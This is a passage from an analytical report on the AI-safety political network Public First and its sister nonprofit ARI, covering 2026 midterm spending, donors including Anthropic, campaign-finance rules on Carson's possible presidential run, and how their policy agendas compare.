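The choice of candidates also drew criticism from the left. In North Carolina's 4th district, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $1.6 million in the final week of the Democratic primary to help the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, against Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner who had promised to take on the AI lobby. The Nation (2026) objected that House Democrats had put Foushee on a commission to develop AI rules and that an AI company's allies had then paid for her campaign ads.

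Critics have also complained that some of the candidates Public First backed had made no firm commitments on AI safety. The complaint has some force in Foushee's case, since her seat on a commission is weak evidence of how she will vote. It applies less to Bores and Wiener, who had both written AI laws before Public First spent anything on them. The network could most easily answer the complaint by publishing what it asks of candidates before it supports them.

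### Results in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 3 elections, and most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that anger over data centers had helped Democrats in important races and that the industry's super PACs had struggled to turn money into victories.

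Public First's own spending cannot explain much of this, because its super PACs put only about $1.1 million into the general election, by Sledge's count. Comparing his primary figures with Transformer's later ones suggests that the money went to four races. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, and a smaller sum for Brian Poindexter, an Ohio Democrat. Defending Our Values PAC spent roughly $258,000 each on the Republicans John Cowan of Georgia and Alexandra Mealer of Texas. Poindexter, Cowan and Mealer had therefore won their primaries with Public First's support, a better result than Bores's. But the amounts were tiny in an election cycle with more than $11 billion in political advertising.

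Voters' mood is a more likely cause. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to Gage. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #85* that more people named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and concluded that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear.

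Two newer groups had better records. Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates and Guardrails Alliance targeted five, and all of them lost. These records are weak evidence of how well the ads worked, because the groups attacked Republicans in a year when Democrats won by wide margins. Public First's commitment to supporting both parties made a perfect record much less likely.

Public First has a stronger claim to have weakened Leading the Future. Leading the Future's network reported no new donations from July through September. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff protested, and a representative of Conway said the investor regretted giving at all. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, mostly in safe seats, while its network held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

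Hashim and Irwin attribute the decline to mistakes by Leading the Future, which alienated some of its donors with partisan moves, misjudged how OpenAI's employees would react, and underestimated both its opponents' money and the public's wish for regulation. Public First supplied much of that opposing money and nearly matched its rival in the primaries, spending $23.3 million of the two networks' $50.7 million total. It probably made attacks on supporters of regulation more expensive and less frightening. It is impossible to tell from these results how much Public First contributed to the decline compared with the public's turn against data centers.

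### A possible presidential campaign

On November 13, 2026, Politico reported that Carson was likely to run for president, though he had not declared his candidacy. Politico mentioned "a push from like-minded donor groups" and said the midterm results had emboldened AI safety advocates, as quoted in Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026).

If Carson ran for office, he would have to change his role at Public First. Federal law treats people as candidates once they raise or spend more than $5,000 on a campaign, and they must then register within 15 days. Before that, they may "test the waters" with polls and travel, but they have to pay for these with money that meets the ordinary contribution limits.

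Candidates may not raise or spend money on federal elections outside those limits. The ban also covers any group that a candidate "directly or indirectly" establishes, finances, maintains or controls. A super PAC depends on unlimited gifts, so Carson could not keep running Jobs and Democracy PAC while seeking the presidency. He could still ask people to give it up to $5,000 each. The super PACs could buy ads supporting him if they did not coordinate with his campaign. Sharing a media firm with the campaign would be risky, because the firm could not use what it knew of the campaign's plans when buying the super PACs' ads.

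Resigning might not be enough, because the ban covers groups a candidate established as well as those he controls, and Carson co-founded the network. Under FEC rules, a founder can seek a ruling that his connection to a group has ended by presenting evidence that all material ties were cut at least two years earlier. If Carson had cut his ties on the day of Politico's report, the two years would have ended on November 13, 2028, six days after the presidential election. He could argue that the rule should not apply to a group he founded before he became a candidate, but the super PACs would take a legal risk by continuing to accept unlimited gifts while he ran.

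## Donors, staff and positions the two organizations share

Carson is the only person publicly known to work for both ARI and the Public First network. The two organizations have very similar published positions on AI, but ARI refuses corporate donations, while the largest known donor to Public First Action is an AI company.

### ARI's donors

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) names three organizations among its supporters: Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action. It also names Carson and Gastfriend among its individual donors. ARI presents the list as partial and gives no amounts.

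Amounts are public for only one of the three organizations. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $3 million over two years for ARI and another $3 million over two years for CRI, ARI's sister nonprofit. Both grants came from its program on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

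Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, which uses tax data, lists a grant of $2,948,728 to ARI in fiscal year 2025 from a fund affiliated with Open Philanthropy. Impala, another database of nonprofits, lists a grant of about $2.9 million from the same fund in 2024. Both entries probably record the same $3 million grant to ARI. Nonprofits usually record a multi-year pledge in full at the start, so if Open Philanthropy made both of its grants in 2024, it supplied about 60 percent of ARI's and CRI's combined revenue that year.

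ARI has a rule against accepting money from for-profit companies or foreign entities, and it says its donors have no control over its work. The rule does not cover donations from companies' employees or shareholders.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, for a total of $40 million. Carson leads both groups, but ARI's rule against taking money from AI companies would have barred it from accepting either gift.

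The February announcement mentioned no limit on how Public First Action could use the money, and many news outlets assumed it would pay for campaign ads. Two months later an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred using the money to influence federal elections, as reported in Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, had asked whether the gift complied with the law on government contractors. The July announcement described a wider restriction, under which neither gift could go toward electing anyone to federal, state or local office.

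Federal contractors may not contribute to candidates, parties or political committees, and in 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* reported in late 2025 that a contractor could give to a 501(c)(4), which could then pass the money to a super PAC. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen said that earmarking a gift for this purpose would still be illegal, but that the FEC rarely enforced the ban. At the time, neither Carson nor a Public First spokesperson would promise to refuse Anthropic's money. Anthropic's restriction prevents such a transfer, as long as Public First Action honors it.

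Still, the restriction does not fully separate Anthropic's money from elections. A gift that pays for staff, polling and issue ads frees other donors' money for campaigns. It also helps the group comply with the tax rule that a 501(c)(4) cannot make elections its main activity. Nonprofits usually take this to mean that less than half of their spending can go to elections. Public First Action gave its super PACs about $24.3 million through September, so under that interpretation it has to spend more than that on other work. Anthropic's $40 million would be enough to cover this, but no public record shows how much of it the group has spent, or on what.

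Issue ads can also come close to campaigning. In one ad, Public First Action told viewers "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer noted that tax law may not treat such an ad as political activity, because it contains no direct instruction on how to vote. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's money paid for the ad.

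### Named and unnamed donors to the super PACs

The ban on donations from contractors does not apply to their employees. Public First PAC reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million of his own money in May 2026. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave the PAC $400,000 in June and has given $100,000 to each of the network's other two super PACs.

Individuals gave about $4.3 million to the three super PACs through September, according to donor lists compiled by Transformer. Anthropic employees, including Amodei, gave about 78 percent of that. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave about $355,000, or 8 percent. The largest individual donor who didn't work for an AI company was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

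Much more money came through Public First Action. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from anonymous donors. Public First Action had given them that amount, and its only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had barred the use of its gift in elections, so the money had to come from someone else. By the same reasoning, the total had reached $24.3 million by the end of September, about 82 percent of what the three super PACs had raised.

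Transformer found this ironic because Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. Leading the Future names its donors, but it finances Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. OpenAI's president also donates to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections.

Public First Action replied that, as a general policy, it does not comment on its donors. Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common. Shaw (2026), in *The shell game donors use to hide their identities*, found that three super PACs aligned with party leaders in Congress received about $44 million through affiliated nonprofits in the first quarter of 2026.

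But Public First relies more heavily on anonymous money than at least one of those super PACs. Issue One, which campaigns for changes to political finance law, calculated that the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, got 26 percent of the money it has raised since January 2025 from an affiliated nonprofit. The share for Public First's super PACs is about three times as high.

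The anonymity also makes it harder for Public First to show that it is independent of Anthropic. When Public First announced in June that it had raised more than $80 million, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. Subtracting that gift and the named individuals' donations leaves at least $55 million from donors the public cannot identify. If these donors are numerous and have no stake in Anthropic, naming them would be the network's best answer to its critics.

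#### Donors to both organizations

No institution is publicly known to have given to both ARI and Public First, but at least one individual gave to political committees linked to each. A research scientist at Adobe gave $5,000 to ARI PAC, and Transformer's tracker lists a donor with the same name and employer who gave $1,000 each to Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

A self-employed trader is probably a second such donor. ARI PAC recorded him at an Arizona address. Campaign Finance Dashboard, which copies FEC data, shows a $5,000 gift to Defending Our Values PAC from a New York trader with the same two names in reverse order. These gifts are too small to matter to either organization's finances. A large donor to ARI could also have given to Public First Action without the public knowing.

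### Anthropic's commercial interest

Citation Needed reports that some critics suspect Anthropic of using Public First to push policies that would benefit its business. It also describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company, which is too strong, since Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the announced total by June and its second gift probably raised its share to around 40 percent. Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI and a few wealthy individuals, who together have given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms.

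In its February announcement, Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit and said that effective regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. The policies partly support that claim, but some would also help Anthropic. Export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with American ones. Anthropic also wants action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Such action would directly protect the product Anthropic sells.

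Other parts of the agenda could cost Anthropic money. Opposing preemption leaves it subject to the laws of many states, when it could be lobbying for a single lenient federal standard. In July it also called for civil penalties and a way for the government to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Either could be used against Anthropic. Large companies sometimes support regulation because small competitors cannot afford to comply, but Anthropic says transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Those rules could still help it compete with another large lab that spends less on safety.

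Carson has answered the charge partly by pointing to his other donors. He told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had given to Public First Action (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). The super PACs' records show gifts from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check the rest of his claim. The disclosed gifts from employees of rival labs total about a tenth of those from Anthropic's staff. They show that some people outside Anthropic share the network's aims, but they are weak evidence of who has influence over it.

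ARI's record in 2025 is better evidence. It fought the moratorium on state AI laws and supported strict chip controls before Public First existed and while refusing corporate money. Carson therefore did not adopt these positions in return for Anthropic's $40 million. Anthropic may still have chosen to fund an agenda that suited it, and Public First Action might hesitate to oppose its largest known donor. A public disagreement between them over an important bill would be a better test than the agenda they already share.

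### Staff and contractors

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation listed 38 people on its staff page, including a non-resident fellow. It had reported eight employees for 2024. Public First has named far fewer people, including Carson, Stewart, spokesperson Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez and Public First PAC treasurer M'Liss Hadley. Of these four, only Carson is on ARI's page.

ARI has its own communications team and a PAC assistant, who presumably works on ARI PAC. Gastfriend, the treasurer of ARI PAC, has no known title at Public First.

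The committees' payments show no shared contractors either. From April through June 2026, Public First PAC paid $45,000 to The Money Wheel, a compliance and accounting firm in Phoenix, $15,000 to Minnow Co, a communications consultant in San Francisco, and about $2,000 to the law firm Steptoe. None is among the lobbying firms that ARI is known to have hired. In the three weeks covered by its June report, ARI PAC paid no consultants, and its only operating cost was $166.30 in card processing fees.

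ARI PAC's address, on 17th Street, also differs from that of Public First PAC and Jobs and Democracy PAC, which use the same building on F Street in Washington. This is weak evidence that the organizations are separate, because Public First PAC's address includes a private mailbox number and may not be where anyone works.

The two organizations may have other links that public lists don't show. A nonprofit's annual tax return names only the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000. ARI's 2024 return covers a period before Public First existed. If Public First Action uses the calendar year, its 2026 return is not due until May 2027, and it can request a six-month extension. That return should show whether Public First Action made any large grants to ARI. ARI's rule might not forbid such a grant, because Public First Action is a nonprofit, even though some of its money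 came from a corporation.

### Published positions

The table compares Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* with Public First Action's agenda as Anthropic described it in February. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) summarized the group's aims similarly.

| Issue | ARI | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Opposed until strong federal rules exist | Opposed unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards |
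| Transparency | Reporting rules for the largest models and protection for whistleblowers | More public information on how leading companies manage risks |
| Child safety | No separate item | No separate item, but prominent in its public statements |
| Chip exports | Stricter controls, more money for enforcement and identity checks on cloud customers | Controls that keep the US ahead of its authoritarian adversaries |
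| Severe risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned AI | AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks |

The two organizations hold nearly identical positions on preemption, and Carson's own statements match them. He told CNBC that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Neither organization defends state regulation unconditionally, but neither specifies how strong a federal law would have to be to justify preemption, which is likely to be the hardest question in any negotiation.

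ARI, which lobbies on individual bills, has a more detailed agenda. It wants companies to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the government to track large clusters of computing power. It also wants faster permits for data centers. That proposal fits awkwardly with its more recent attention to public support for restricting data center construction, though a law could speed up permits while setting stricter conditions.

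Child safety is more prominent in both organizations' public work than in their formal agendas. ARI's priorities include action against nonconsensual deepfakes, and it supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Public First's early ad for Marsha Blackburn was about children's safety. In a June press release quoted by Axios, Stewart listed protecting children first among issues he said were not partisan. The issue appeals to voters in both parties.

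The two organizations differ most clearly on loss of control over AI. ARI lists misalignment among its emerging risks and wants public money for research on it. Public First Action does not mention it in its four priorities, and its section on severe risks covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks, which it calls the nearest-term dangers. This may be a choice about what to tell voters, since Carson's statement at the launch of Public First referred to risks to "humanity". Public First Action therefore has the narrower agenda on loss of control, although it has more money than ARI and many of its known donors worry about that risk.

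### Legal powers and the separation of Carson's roles

ARI and Public First Action are both 501(c)(4)s, so they have the same legal powers. ARI could buy campaign ads or give money to a super PAC, and Public First Action could hire lobbyists. Either could accept an unrestricted corporate gift. They divide the work by choice, and ARI also chooses to refuse corporate money.

By law, ARI PAC can give money to candidates, but Public First's super PACs cannot. CRI, as a charity, must stay out of elections.

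Carson's two jobs create a practical risk under the ban on coordination. ARI lobbies members of Congress, and Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Carson leads, may buy ads to help elect the same people. Talking to a legislator about a bill is not coordination. But if a candidate told Carson what ads the campaign needed and the super PAC then bought them, the FEC could treat the ads as an illegal contribution. FEC rules offer some protection to groups with a written firewall policy, which stops people who work with a campaign from sharing what they learn with those who plan the ads, but such a policy is of little use when the same person does both.

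Neither ARI nor Public First appears to have published rules for keeping Carson's roles separate. His ARI staff page entry lists his past posts at the University of Tulsa, in Congress and at the Pentagon but doesn't mention Public First. The organizations may have internal rules on how he divides his time, which meetings he avoids and who makes decisions when their interests conflict. At ARI, those decisions could fall to the board, which has only three members listed on Impala: Carson, Gastfriend and Thomas Adelson.
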